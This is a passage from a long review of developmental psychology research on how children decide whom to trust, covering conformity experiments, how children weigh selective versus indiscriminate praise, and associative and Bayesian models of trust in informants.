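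These children were right 97 per cent of the time when the books matched. When the books differed, they gave the majority's answer on 37.5 per cent of trials, and 18 of the 24 children did so at least once. Girls conformed about twice as often as boys, a difference that Haun and Tomasello could not satisfactorily explain and that did not appear in the next experiment.

In the second experiment, with 18 new groups, each child said her answer aloud if the lamp in her booth was on. If it was off, she pointed silently to the animal, so that only the experimenter knew her choice. In both cases she had already heard the others' answers. Each child had six trials of each kind. Children gave the majority's answer on 34 of 108 trials (31.5 per cent) when they spoke and 10 of 108 (9.3 per cent) when they pointed.

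If the children had believed that the others were right, they should have pointed to the majority's answer about as often as they said it. They therefore conformed mostly because others could hear them. Some of them may have been persuaded, since in private they chose the majority's answer ten times and the other wrong answer only five times, but these numbers are too small to show much. It is less clear why they wanted to agree in public. Research cited by Haun and Tomasello suggests that children don't understand how to manage other people's impressions of them until about eight. A four-year-old may just have learned that saying what everyone else says is a good way to avoid an argument.

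### What the deferring children knew

These experiments are direct evidence that young children can distinguish an approved answer from a true one. The same child gave the majority's answer when speaking and the correct one when pointing or building a bridge, so agreeing with the majority had not replaced her own judgement of the picture or the line. In most conflicting-informants tasks, each child gives only one kind of answer, so this comparison isn't possible.

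They also show how much children's public answers can depend on other people. Someone who heard only what the children said aloud would conclude that many couldn't tell a long line from a short one.

But the children could see the truth for themselves, so unlike the girl with the blue toy, they did not have to decide which speaker was reliable. Fusaro and Harris's four-year-olds did follow the onlookers' approval when they had no other evidence. Nor did anyone in these experiments praise the children or reward them over a long period for agreeing. A child who keeps her own view of a line through four short films might still be unable to think independently about a belief she can't check, if people have smiled for years whenever she repeats it.

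Some of the children who deferred also seem to have overrated the people they deferred to. In Corriveau and Harris's experiments, most children said that the women were "not very good" at finding the big line, but those who had gone along with the women were less likely to say so consistently. They were also more likely to misremember what the women had done, usually by saying that the women had picked the longest line. Three-year-olds had misremembered their own teacher's naming errors in much the same way. It isn't clear whether thinking well of the women led these children to defer or resulted from it. Either way, a child who gets the line right but forgets that the women got it wrong can't use their mistake to judge what they later tell her about something she can't see.

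## Do children check praise, or simply believe it?

Praise, unlike a smile, makes a claim as well as showing approval. Clara called the girl's drawing the best she had ever seen, and to check that, the girl has to ask whether something that pleases her is true. Experiments on praise are therefore the closest test of whether children can discount approval.

Praise is ambiguous because the speaker may want to give an accurate opinion, to make the listener feel good, or both. A listener who knows the speaker's habits can partly resolve this ambiguity. For example, a colleague's praise is good evidence that a talk went well if she praises only the best talks, but weak evidence if she praises every talk.

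### A teacher who praises everything

Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, tested whether four- and five-year-olds take such habits into account. Each child traced two shapes, and the experimenter put the tracings away in separate envelopes. The child then watched two films in which a teacher looked at six tracings by a boy called Johnny. Three followed the lines closely and three plainly did not. One teacher said "Wow, that's great!" about all six and put a star on each. The other said this only about the three good ones, and called the bad ones "okay" in an equally friendly tone and gave them no star.

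The experimenter took the envelopes out of the room and brought them back with a different teacher's star on each. She said that each teacher had looked at one tracing and called it great. The child, who could not see either tracing, then had to pick the best one to show to her own teacher. Of the 40 children, 29 (72.5 per cent) picked the one that the selective teacher had praised (p = .006). In a similar experiment, 87 per cent of 86 adults did so.

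Some arithmetic shows why this was the better choice. Suppose a girl wants to estimate how often each teacher praises good tracings and bad ones. She has seen only three of each, so she adds one imagined praised tracing and one imagined unpraised tracing to each count, to avoid concluding that a teacher always or never does something. The selective teacher praised three good tracings out of three, which becomes four out of five, or 0.8. She praised none of the three bad ones, which becomes one out of five, or 0.2. If the girl's own tracing was as likely to be good as bad, the chance that it is good after this teacher has praised it is

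(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The indiscriminate teacher's figure is 0.8 for good and bad tracings alike, so her praise leaves the chance at 0.5, where it started.

The selective teacher also praised less often, so children might simply have valued the rarer praise. Asaba and colleagues ran another experiment, with 23 four-year-olds, in which both teachers praised three of six tracings. The selective teacher praised the good ones as before, while the other praised the bad ones and called the good ones okay. Seventeen children (73.9 per cent) chose the tracing that the selective teacher had praised (p = .03), so how often each teacher gave praise can't alone explain their choices.

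| What the teacher praised | Chance that she praises a good tracing | Chance that she praises a bad tracing | Chance that a tracing she has praised is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the three good tracings | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All six tracings | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Only the three bad tracings | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If children reasoned in this way, they might have favoured the selective teacher more strongly in the second experiment, where the other teacher's praise was a sign of bad work. The preference was about the same, but two more children choosing her would have raised it to 83 per cent, so the comparison is weak evidence. Children may instead have simply avoided the teacher who made more mistakes, since calling a wobbly tracing great is a mistake, much like calling a spoon a duck. They could do this without working out how informative her praise was. Either way, the children compared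 praise with the work it described, and used the result to judge praise of their own work.

The children don't seem to have recognized why a teacher might praise everything. When the experimenter asked which teacher was trying to be nice, 93 per cent of adults chose the one who praised everything. In the first experiment with children, 55 per cent did, which is no better than guessing. Asaba and colleagues suggest that children may not distinguish trying to be nice from being nice, or may have repeated their previous choice. A child may also learn to ignore a teacher's praise without knowing why she gives it.

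The conditions made it easier for children to check the praise. The tracings were plainly good or bad, and the researchers left out children who could not tell which were better or remember what each teacher had praised. The children attended a university preschool and watched films of the teachers praising somebody else. At home, the quality of a drawing is harder to judge, and the person praising it is often a parent.

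### When the accurate speaker says "mean"

Children seem much less discerning in other experiments. Many of these concern the positivity bias, children's tendency to accept favourable evaluations more readily than unfavourable ones. In *Trust in testimony about strangers*, Boseovski (2012) tested this bias against a record of accuracy, using evaluations of people instead of tracings.

The 109 children were aged three to seven. Each watched either four films in which somebody treated another person well, such as by sharing a chocolate bar, or four in which somebody behaved badly, such as by wrecking a sandcastle. After each film, a woman and a girl disagreed about whether this person was "nice" or "mean", and the same one was right every time. Boseovski kept only the children who, at least three times out of four, could say who had been wrong. The children then saw pictures of two strangers.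 The accurate informant called one stranger nice and the other mean, and the inaccurate informant disagreed both times.

Children agreed with the accurate informant 75 per cent of the time when she said "nice", but 38.5 per cent of the time when she said "mean". Nearly half called both strangers nice, while about a quarter followed the accurate informant both times. Another 24 children, who saw the same pictures without hearing from anyone, said "nice" 87.5 per cent of the time.

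This last figure may explain much of the bias. A child who is 87.5 per cent sure that a stranger is nice puts the odds at 7 to 1. Suppose that the accurate informant's "mean" is as informative as the selective teacher's praise, so that the informant is four times as likely to say it of a mean person as of a nice one. The odds then fall to 7 to 4, or a 64 per cent chance that the stranger is nice. The children said "nice" about 62 per cent of the time in this situation. The close match is partly luck, since the 4 comes from a different experiment and a group's answers are not one child's degree of belief. But the calculation shows that a child could take an accurate informant's bad report seriously and still reject it, because she strongly expected the stranger to be nice. Most people are nice to small children, so she may have good reason to expect this.

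Two of the results don't fit this explanation. When the accurate informant said "nice" and the inaccurate one said "mean", children should have become surer that the stranger was nice. Instead, they called the stranger nice less often than children who had heard nothing (75 per cent against 87.5), perhaps because the word "mean" worried some of them no matter who said it.

The children's answers also depended on what they had watched. Those who had seen kind behaviour said "nice" 92 per cent of the time when the accurate informant said it and 63 per cent when she said "mean", so her word influenced them. Those who had seen unkind behaviour said "nice" about 60 per cent of the time in both cases. These children had heard one informant correctly call four people mean while the other called all four nice. They knew who had been wrong, but as a group they trusted the accurate informant no more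 than the one who called everyone nice, much like a teacher who praises everything.

Watching four unkind acts may have made those children expect less of strangers. That could explain why they said "nice" less often overall, but not why they ignored the record.

### An expert who dislikes the picture

In *Role of Expertise, Consensus, and Informational Valence in Children's Performance Judgments*, Boseovski, Marble and Hughes (2016) told 96 children, nearly all aged four to eight, about a child who drew a picture or played some music. An expert, a child who had taken many classes and practised at every opportunity, thought the work was very good or very bad. Either one or three other children, who seldom drew or played, thought the opposite. The illustrations hid the work, so participants could judge it only from these opinions.

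When the expert liked the work, children said she was right 95 per cent of the time. When she disliked it, they said she was right 19 per cent of the time. It made little difference whether one child or three disagreed with her. About half of the children explained their choice by pointing to the favourable verdict ("because he said it was good"), and fewer than one in ten mentioned expertise. Of the 96 children, 88 said the work was good in both of the stories they heard, although they had neither seen nor heard the work.

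Nearly all the children remembered how much each character knew. When asked whom they would rather learn from, six- to eight-year-olds chose the expert 75 per cent of the time even when she had been harsh. Younger children showed no preference between a harsh expert and her rivals. The older children therefore recognized the expert's skill and wanted to learn from her, but most still rejected her verdict.

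In a second experiment with 48 children, the expert said the work "still needs work" and had some mistakes, while the others said it was finished and had none. As before, the work was hidden. This time, the test statistics imply that 20 of the 24 younger children and 18 of the 24 older ones said the expert was right. Half of the children now mentioned expertise when explaining their choice, and 29 of the 48 agreed that the work needed more effort.

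So children can accept unfavourable news from an expert about something they can't see. The milder wording may have helped by sounding less hurtful, or by suggesting that the expert wanted to help. But it also changed what the two sides were claiming. Whether a picture is very bad is partly a matter of taste, whereas an expert should be better than a beginner at spotting mistakes. Even a child who expects a beginner's picture to be good would find it hard to believe that it has no mistakes.

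In the first experiment, children tended to call the people who praised the work nice and those who criticized it mean. They might therefore have believed the praise because they liked the person who gave it, just as children often believe a nice speaker about an object's name. To separate praise from niceness, Croce and Boseovski told 123 children aged four to eight about a painting that the children could not see. A "really nice" character said it looked very bad, and a "really mean" one said it looked very good. Both characters had taken many art classes.

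Ninety-seven of the children (79 per cent) believed the mean character, and most said this was because she had praised the painting. Eighty would also ask her about another painting. Yet they described her as mean, and about 61 per cent would rather have the nice critic as a friend. Praise can therefore persuade children even when it comes from somebody they don't like.

This tendency grew with age. Thirteen of the 24 four-year-olds believed the mean character, no different from guessing, compared with 23 of the 24 eight-year-olds. In experiments on the names of things, children get better between three and six at giving a speaker's knowledge more weight than her charm. Evidently, children can get better at this while also becoming more willing to believe a favourable judgment.

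The children who believed the praise were not necessarily wrong, because the story gave them no way to tell who was right. A mean person is unlikely to flatter, so her praise is some evidence that the painting is good. But a nice person is unlikely to condemn a painting without good reason, so her criticism is some evidence that it is bad. If the two cancel out, a child can rely only on what she already expected of the painting.

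### Belief or tact

A child who says the critic is wrong may only be trying to be kind. In the experiments with lines and picture books, children gave a majority's wrong answer aloud far more often than they acted on it. Children might likewise accept privately that a picture is bad but think it rude to say so.

In *Is honesty always the best policy?*, Marble, Boseovski and Hill (2021) gave some children a reason for an expert's bluntness. All 121 children, aged four to eight, heard that an expert thought another child's work was very bad and that one or three non-experts thought it was very good. Some also heard that the expert had promised the teacher to tell the truth, even if it hurt people's feelings. Others heard that the expert was the teacher's helper, and the rest heard no reason for the criticism.

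The promise affected what children thought the expert should say. When she had made it, 85 per cent thought she should tell the teacher the work was very bad, compared with 49 per cent when she was a helper and 43 per cent when they had heard no reason. Of the six- to eight-year-olds who heard about the promise, 83 per cent thought she should also tell the child who had made the work. Most children knew this would make the child sad. But when the researchers asked who was right about the work, only 23 per cent of all the children chose the expert, and the promise did not affect this choice.

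So the older children did not reject the criticism just because they didn't want anyone to hear it. Tact may still have influenced their own verdicts, since the expert had promised to be honest and they had not. Other evidence suggests that children of this age worry about feelings. Marble and colleagues report that Heyman, Fu and colleagues (2009), in *Children's reasoning about evaluative feedback*, asked 6- to 11-year-olds whether a skilled player should be honest with a beginner who was playing badly. Six- to eight-year-olds were more likely than older children to say no, and some children explained that honesty would hurt the beginner's feelings.

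In *Selective Skepticism*, Heyman, Fu and Lee (2013) studied American and Chinese children's beliefs about a teacher's feedback. Children were more sceptical when the teacher told a girl that her essay was the worst in the class than when the teacher called it the best. Every class has one best essay and one worst, so the two claims are equally likely to be true of a given girl before anyone has read the essays. Heyman and her co-authors' selective scepticism hypothesis is that children doubt criticism because it conflicts with their favourable expectations. But the children in this study could also have been protecting the girl's feelings.

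Tact is a poor explanation for children's responses in an experiment about an animal. *Content counts* (Marble and Boseovski, 2020), a review of how children respond to evaluations, describes how three- to seven-year-olds heard about a cuscus, an Australian marsupial, from a zookeeper and from a woman "just like your mom". One said that cuscuses were dirty and hunted other creatures, and the other said that they were small and cuddly. The children could then reach into a crate that supposedly held a cuscus but actually held a stuffed toy.

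Three- to five-year-olds tended to believe the zookeeper, whether her account was pleasant or not. Six- and seven-year-olds believed whoever spoke well of the cuscus. Their willingness to put a hand in the crate was also related to their belief in the pleasant account, not to what the zookeeper had said. They had no artist's feelings to protect, and a child who was only being polite about the cuscus would presumably have kept her hand out of the crate. At least some of the older children's positivity therefore seems to be genuine belief.

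### Teachers who give prizes

Approval might also influence whom children believe about unrelated matters. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types on Preschool Children’s Selective Trust*, showed 169 kindergarten children, aged three to six, a cartoon in which a boy called Lele finished four activities, such as building with blocks. One teacher praised him each time and gave him a prize, while the other only stated a fact, such as "Lele, you have finished building." The children then chose which teacher to ask about new objects and whose names for the objects to accept.

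The children preferred the teacher who gave the prizes, although they had not received any from her. The youngest class chose to ask her 79 per cent of the time and accepted the names she gave 80 per cent of the time. In the two older classes, the figures were between 69 and 73 per cent. This preference is at least as strong as the usual one for a more accurate speaker, which averaged 67 per cent in Sobel and Finiasz's meta-analysis.

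The experiment doesn't test whether rewards outweigh accuracy when children decide whom to trust. Neither teacher said anything false or named any objects in the cartoon, so the children had no record of accuracy to weigh against the prizes. Lele had also finished every activity, so he had arguably earned them. Children may have seen the teacher who noticed and rewarded his finished work as competent, and the one who barely responded as inattentive or cold.

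Lele never failed at anything in the cartoon, so children could not see whether the first teacher was selective. If he had left half of the activities unfinished, one teacher could have rewarded only the finished ones and another could have rewarded everything. Children's choice between these two teachers would then show whether they preferred generosity or good judgement.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the children's choices may reflect liking more than a judgment of credibility. The teacher who gave prizes also seems to have been the red one for every child, so children may have chosen her partly because they liked red. The difference between the youngest and oldest classes is also uncertain because it was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test (p = .06).

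In a second study, with 176 other children, one teacher gave prizes without praise and the other gave praise without prizes. The youngest class showed no preference. Some older children favoured the teacher who gave prizes, but this varied with their sex and the question, so it is hard to conclude much from it.

### Does seeing the work make the difference?

Asaba and colleagues suggest that children check praise when they have seen the work being praised. This would explain why the children in their experiments checked it and those in earlier studies did not. In the earlier studies, children knew nothing about the work except what the informants said, so they may have relied on how nice the praise sounded.

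The experiments with hidden paintings and music mostly fit this account. The result for the milder expert is an exception, because the children believed her unfavourable verdict even though they could not see or hear that work either. Children therefore don't always choose the most favourable opinion when the work is hidden.

Boseovski's experiment is a more serious problem. The children in it watched four people behave well or badly before hearing the informants' verdicts, although Asaba and colleagues count it among the studies that gave children nothing to check. Like the children who saw Johnny's tracings, these children could judge the informants' accuracy for themselves, and then had to rely on the informants about something they could not judge. Many still sided with the favourable verdict.

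Children could learn less from the informants' records than from the teachers', though. Each child saw only good or only bad behaviour, so an informant who was always right also said the same word every time. A child who had heard her say "mean" four times could not know whether she would call anyone nice. The selective teacher had looked at both good and bad tracings and treated them differently. Seeing the work may help children most when it shows them that a speaker's praise depends on quality.

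Children don't always learn from seeing how well they did. In *Young children's overestimation of performance*, Chinese and Dutch four- and five-year-olds overestimated how well they would do on a motor task and a memory task. They generally kept doing so after clear feedback, although children this age can usually remember how they just performed. The children in Asaba and colleagues' study judged the teachers by another child's tracings, and they might have judged less accurately if the indiscriminate teacher had been praising their own.

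The purpose of the choice may matter too. The children with the envelopes had to find their best tracing to show to their teacher, so they had a reason to want an accurate opinion. Nothing depended on what they said about a fictional child's painting. Yet the six- and seven-year-olds with the cuscus had something at stake and still preferred the pleasant account. Children who are struggling may want comfort more than an assessment. In *Choosing the One Who Sees You* (2026), five- and six-year-olds with a difficult task were more likely to seek help from an adult who acknowledged their feelings than from one who dismissed them, though three- and four-year-olds were not. But children can want comfort from someone without believing what she says about their work.

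The most important difference between the experiments may be that both teachers called the child's tracing great, so no child had to accept that her work was bad to choose correctly. Suppose a child began with odds of 7 to 1 that each of her tracings was good, matching other children's optimism about strangers. The selective teacher's praise would raise those odds to 28 to 1, or about 97 per cent, while the indiscriminate teacher's praise would leave them at 7 to 1, or 87.5 per cent. She could pick the right envelope and still think highly of both tracings. In the experiments on strangers, paintings and music, believing the accurate or expert informant often meant accepting a harsh verdict that contradicted what the child expected.

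This would also explain why the milder expert fared better, because a picture can be good and still need some work. Four- and five-year-olds seem able to tell whose praise is worth more, but they and older children seem to resist outright condemnation, even from an expert.

To test this directly, an experimenter could have both teachers judge the same hidden tracing, with the selective one calling it okay and the indiscriminate one calling it great. A child who had thought the tracing equally likely to be good or bad should now put the chance that it is good at 20 per cent. But if she had started at 7 to 1 in favour of good, she should still put it at about 64 per cent, and could reasonably go on thinking it was good. The experimenter would therefore have to ask how good she thought the tracing was before she heard from either teacher, and then see how far her opinion fell.

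## What kind of reasoning lies behind children's choices?

The girl may decide that the blue toy is a blicket because she has worked out that Ruth knows what things are called and Clara doesn't. But she could also have stopped listening to Clara after the odd remarks about spoons, without thinking about what either of them knows. An experimenter who records only her answer can't tell which happened.

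Psychologists have offered three accounts. One is that children form a generally positive association with accurate speakers and so learn from them more readily. Another is that children infer what a speaker knows and intends. The third is that children can do both, and which they do depends on the task. The table lists some situations where the accounts lead to different predictions.

| | Association or glow | Inference | Both |
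|---|---|---|---|
| One speaker names things well and the other badly, and the child needs someone strong | Child picks the good namer | No preference | Child picks the good namer |
| One speaker names things well and the other is strong, and the child needs someone strong | No clear preference | Child picks the strong one | Child picks the strong one |
| A speaker teaches a name and only later makes mistakes | Child keeps the name | Child doubts the name | Child doubts the name if she reasons about it |
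| A speaker makes mistakes because she can't see | Child avoids her | Child forgives her | Depends on the task |

### Planets and cooks

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes makes the sceptical case in *Who Knows?* (2016), where she compares two ways of conforming to a rule. A planet moves in an ellipse without knowing anything about ellipses, whereas a cook who waits for the oil to smoke knows the rule and could state it. Heyes thinks that children under four or five are like planets when they copy other people's actions. Their behaviour fits rules such as "copy when uncertain", but only the scientists watching them know those rules.

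On this view, associative learning explains children's choices. It forms links between events and depends on prediction error, the gap between what a learner expected and what happened. Animals and people also pay more attention to cues that have predicted things well in the past. In *When does social learning become cultural learning?* (2017), Heyes uses this to reinterpret an experiment with 14-month-olds. An adult looked into a container, said "Wow" and looked happy. Some infants then found a toy in the container, and others found it empty. Those who had found it empty were later less likely to copy the adult when she touched a light with her forehead. They may have decided that she was unreliable, or they may only have learned that her behaviour predicted nothing interesting, and so watched her less closely. Learning has similar effects on attention in pigeons, though few people think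 pigeons have a concept of reliability.

Heyes's review covers the copying of actions but not verbal testimony. In a reply to critics, *Rattling the cage and opening the door* (2017), she extends the idea to infants learning words. If a speaker's words have not matched the objects in view, infants may listen less to that speaker's voice and so be less likely to link the speaker's next word to anything.

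A toy calculation shows that such a learner could favour the accurate informant without representing a belief, a lie or the truth. Suppose the girl's readiness to learn from each woman starts at 0.5. It moves a third of the way towards 1 whenever that woman gives a name that fits what the girl sees, and a third of the way towards 0 whenever she gives one that doesn't. Three correct names raise Ruth's score to 0.85, and two wrong ones lower Clara's to 0.22, so the girl will say "blicket".

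Heyes also suggests that signs of approval, such as a smile or "That's right", could make the person who receives them more attractive to a watching child. If Clara's smiles at the girl also made Clara more attractive to her, and each counted for as much as a correct name, five smiles after Clara's two mistakes would raise her total to 0.90, above Ruth's. This learner adds accuracy and approval to the same total, so it could pass the conflicting-informants task simply because nobody had smiled enough. Selective trust alone therefore does not show that a learner has any grasp of truth, which is why the dispute matters to the comparison with language models.

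### What the speaker knows and wants

In *Knowledge matters*, Sobel and Kushnir (2013) defend the second account. They argue that children judge testimony much as they judge evidence about causes, by weighing it against what they already know about the physical and social world. A child who reasons like this has to work out why Clara called the spoon a duck. If Clara couldn't see the spoon, the mistake is weak evidence about her vocabulary. Children excused such mistakes in the tunnel game, but not in the films with the blindfold.

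This account does not require a special faculty for judging people. Heyes points out that Sobel and Kushnir also think the process is general, but describe it as inference instead of association. She is unsure whether experiments can separate the two. Sabbagh, Koenig and Kuhlmeier (2017), in *Conceptual constraints and mechanisms in children's selective learning*, are more confident that association is not enough. They accept that children share basic learning mechanisms with other animals, but think concepts must guide those mechanisms to produce the range of results.

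*The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* found that children preferred an informative speaker even to one who had a perfect record because she stated tautologies. This is hard to explain if children only count how often a speaker is right or wrong.

### A model with two hidden properties

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, turned the idea of inference into a mathematical model. The child hears a label, ℓ, and has to work out three things at once: the true name of the object (s), whether the speaker is knowledgeable (k = 1) or not (k = 0), and whether she is trying to help (h = 1) or to mislead (h = −1). By Bayes' rule,

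P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h).

In this model, the child weighs each combination of speaker type and object name by multiplying how plausible it seemed beforehand by how likely such a speaker would be to give the label she heard. If she already knows the object is a spoon, she learns only about the speaker from the label. If the object is new, she starts with every possible name equally likely and uses what she has learned about the speaker to choose among them.

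The speaker can act only on what she believes, so the model includes her belief about the name, b, and adds up the possibilities:

P(ℓ | s, k, h) = Σ_b P(ℓ | b, h) × P(b | k, s).

A knowledgeable speaker always believes the true name. An ignorant one believes any of the n possible names with probability 1/n. What she says then depends on her aim:

P(ℓ | b, h) ∝ P(b | ℓ, h)^h.

The term on the right is the chance that a listener who hears the label will come to share the speaker's belief. A helpful speaker (h = 1) favours labels that make this more likely, so she usually says what she believes. When the speaker is deceptive (h = −1), the exponent inverts the term, so she favours labels that make it less likely and usually says something other than what she believes.

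Here is an illustration, simpler than the full model. Suppose there are four possible names for each familiar object, and Clara gives three wrong names in a row. The girl began by thinking there was a 0.7 chance that Clara was knowledgeable and a 0.9 chance that she was helpful. Assume that these properties stay fixed and that a knowing deceiver never says the true name. (In the full model both can change from one label to the next, and a deceiver occasionally says the true name.)

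| What Clara may be | Chance beforehand | Chance of three wrong names | Product | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledgeable and deceptive | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Ignorant | 0.30 | 0.75³ = 0.42 | 0.127 | 0.64 |

An ignorant speaker guesses, so her intentions don't affect how often she is wrong. The girl should think Clara probably doesn't know the names, but the chance of deceit has risen from 7 to 36 per cent. After six wrong names it would be 57 per cent, because a guesser would probably have got at least one right by luck.

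Whether a speaker is ignorant or deceptive affects what a child should do next. She can ignore an ignorant speaker, but if a speaker who knows the answer tries to trick her by pointing to one of two cups, she should look under the other.

### What the fit says about three- and four-year-olds

Shafto and colleagues compared the model with results from four sets of experiments on past accuracy, familiar teachers, majorities and liars. The model fitted four-year-olds' choices best when its starting expectation was 0.6 for both knowledge and helpfulness, a mild bias towards trust. The correlation between the model's predictions and the children's choices was 0.82.

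The model explains the majority result. Three people guessing among four names would all agree only one time in 16, so agreement suggests that they know something, provided they haven't copied one another. The liar result shows why the model needs both properties. In Mascaro and Sperber's study, when a puppet known to be a liar looked under two cups and pointed to one, four-year-olds chose the other about 77 per cent of the time. A child who could think only about knowledge would have no reason to do that, because the puppet had looked and knew where the sweet was.

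For three-year-olds, the best-fitting expectation of helpfulness was 0.9. This expectation had a strength of 3, meaning it counted for roughly as much as three past observations, compared with a strength of 1 for the older children. After one act that the child knew to be unhelpful, a four-year-old's expectation would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, but a three-year-old's only from 0.9 to 0.68. This is close to Mascaro and Morin's view that young children are optimists, and it would explain why three-year-olds go on following someone they have heard is a liar.

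The evidence that three-year-olds are strongly optimistic is weaker than the model's fit suggests. Shafto and colleagues chose the strength of 3 themselves, to represent a stronger assumption, and kept the expectation of knowledge the same as for four-year-olds. They showed that strong optimism can reproduce three-year-olds' choices, but did not rule out other explanations. They acknowledge, for example, that three-year-olds may not have understood the word "liar". For the four-year-olds, they entered the warning about the puppet by hand as a low expectation of helpfulness, which accounts for much of the switch to the other cup.

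The model describes what a sensible reasoner would conclude. It is not meant to show that children's brains carry out these calculations, and a child might reach many of the same answers by a cruder method.

### Letting the task decide

Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Development of Selective Trust*, think that children use both reasoning and simpler habits. They point out that children of the same age look naive in some experiments and shrewd in others, so the explanation can't just be that reasoning replaces these habits as children grow up.

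The proposed answer is a dual-process account, a kind common in research on adult thinking. Fast, automatic processes supply a default answer, and slower reasoning sometimes overrules it. Children have at least two defaults. One is to trust whoever is speaking, which would explain the three-year-olds who never found a sticker. The other, for when speakers disagree, is to trust the better one without considering what she is better at. Reasoning takes over only if a child has enough memory and self-control, knows enough about the skills involved, and faces a problem that the defaults don't settle.

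An account with two processes could explain any result by attributing clever answers to one process and foolish answers to the other, unless it predicts in advance which will occur. Hermes and colleagues describe a study that tested such a prediction. Children first met two people who differed in one ability, such as a strong person and a weak one, and preferred the strong one even for naming unfamiliar objects. The same children then met a strong person and a knowledgeable one. Neither was better overall, so the default didn't favor either, and the children chose the strong one to lift things and the knowledgeable one to name things.

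Other findings fit this account. Older children and those with better self-control did better when choosing between two competent people, but not when one was plainly worse. Only children who could say who was smart and who was strong chose sensibly between them. The account also predicts that adults in a hurry will rely on the defaults, and that people will give default answers faster and find them harder to justify. The link with self-control is less certain in games with a lone deceiver, where Hermes and colleagues cite studies that found one but Heyman and colleagues found none.

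### Names learned before the mistakes

If children learn less from inaccurate speakers only because they stop listening, then a speaker's later mistakes should not affect what they have already learned. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* tested this by reversing the usual order. Forty-two five-year-olds watched two women on a screen each point to a different unfamiliar object and call it the "Mido". The women then named familiar things. One named them correctly, while the other called an apple a house. Finally, the experimenter asked the children which object was the Mido.

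Of the 37 children who picked a single object, 29 (78 per cent) picked the one that the accurate woman had named. When the experimenter removed the women's pictures and rearranged the objects, 31 of 40 picked that object. The children had heard the name before either woman had shown whether she was accurate, so they had no reason to listen more closely to one than the other. Those who passed looked at each woman for about 28 seconds while she was naming the familiar things.

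Sixteen of the 29 children who chose the accurate woman's object said they did so because of how well the women named things. Among the 25 children who gave no such reason, 13 chose the accurate woman's object and 12 did not. The experimenters take this to mean that children without an explicit reason had no preference. But four or five of those 12 picked both objects or neither, so some of the 25 may have leaned towards the accurate woman without being able to explain why.

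Association could still explain the main result. If children can come to favour a person because she smiles, they might also come to favour an object because they already link it with someone who has a good record. That would not explain why so many children mentioned accuracy, unless they made up that reason afterwards. Also, if association were enough for the usual task but the reversed task needed reasoning, more children should have passed only the usual one. In fact, the reversed task was no harder than the usual one, which the same children did next. Eight children passed only the usual task and seven passed only the reversed one.

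Heyes suspects that children in Western cultures begin to use reasoned strategies at about four or five, so evidence of reasoning in five-year-olds is consistent with her view. Results from four-year-olds are less clear. In an earlier study, half of them changed their minds about a name after its source proved unreliable, but guessing would produce the same result. *Knowing How You Know* reports that even toddlers re-evaluate words they have learned from an unreliable speaker. This is a greater challenge to Heyes, but toddlers can't give reasons for their choices, so it is harder to rule out that they merely associate the object with the speaker's bad record.

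Other researchers think that reasoning about sources develops later. In *Development of strategic social information seeking*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual task can't show whether children reason this way, because it always gives them a chance to form associations with the speakers. They gave 218 children aged three to eight a locked box and let them choose which of four people to watch. Each person had a box, but only one person's demonstration would help the child open their own. Children chose better with age, and seven- and eight-year-olds did particularly well. But the task required children to compare boxes and work out what a demonstration would reveal, and a child who found this hard might still understand that one speaker knows more words than another.

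### Whether trust spreads

If children trust an informant because of a general good impression, that trust should extend to other subjects. Koenig and Jaswal (2011), in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, tested this with three- and four-year-olds. An experimenter introduced one woman as an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else. On film, she called the dogs by breed ("That's a Basenji dog"), while another woman made plain remarks such as "That's a brown dog". Some children then heard the women give conflicting names for new dogs, and others heard them name unfamiliar artefacts.

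Children favoured the expert on 64 per cent of questions about dogs but only 44 per cent of those about artefacts, which is no different from guessing. They therefore did not treat her as an expert on artefacts. Simply matching words to things doesn't explain why they preferred her on dogs, because they probably did not know the breed names, whereas they could see that the brown dog was brown. They must have used what the experimenter had told them, or taken the unfamiliar words as a sign of knowledge.

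In a second study, incompetence in one subject did affect children's choices in another. One woman knew little about dogs and called them things like "a Sharpei cat", while the other said only "That's a nice one". Children preferred the neutral woman 65 per cent of the time for dogs and 67 per cent for artefacts. Koenig and Jaswal call this a "pitchfork effect", the opposite of a halo effect, and connect it with adults' tendency to give bad information about a person more weight than good. The comparison includes only the 12 to 14 children in each condition who could consistently say which woman knew more or less.

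This spread may be more reasonable than it looks, because both tests were about names, and a grown woman who calls a dog a cat may well have trouble with other words. The spread is harder to justify when it extends to abilities unrelated to language. In a study that Hermes and colleagues describe, children preferred an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one even for tasks that needed strength.

The two sets of results fit together if children mostly avoid the worse person. Koenig and Jaswal's expert had a rival who made no mistakes, so children had nobody to avoid. The rule that Hermes and colleagues call "trust the better" might be "avoid the worse". That would also fit the three-year-olds who trusted speakers less for being wrong but not more for being right.

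When neither informant is worse overall, children can be quite selective about whom they learn from. In a study by Sobel and Corriveau (2010), as Koenig and Jaswal describe it, one informant knew the colour of a pin hidden inside an object, and another knew the colour of a sticker hidden on its back. Neither knew what the other knew. Four-year-olds preferred to learn the object's name from the one who knew what was inside. Children this age think an object's insides have more to do with what kind of thing it is, so the choice makes sense as an inference. A generally better impression of one informant can't explain it, because neither was more knowledgeable overall.

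### Liars and fools

The best test of the two-property model is whether children separate knowledge from good intentions when a speaker is repeatedly wrong. In *Children's and adults' epistemic trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, Ronfard and Lane had 66 children aged four to seven and 62 adults play six rounds of a sticker game with two cups, in which the informant named the wrong cup every time.

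Someone guessing would give six wrong answers out of six once in 64 games. With the starting expectations from the illustration above, that result would put the chance of deceit at 94 per cent. The adults seem to have reasoned in a similar way. As the game went on, they rated the informant as smarter but less nice, and nearly all concluded that she was misleading them on purpose.

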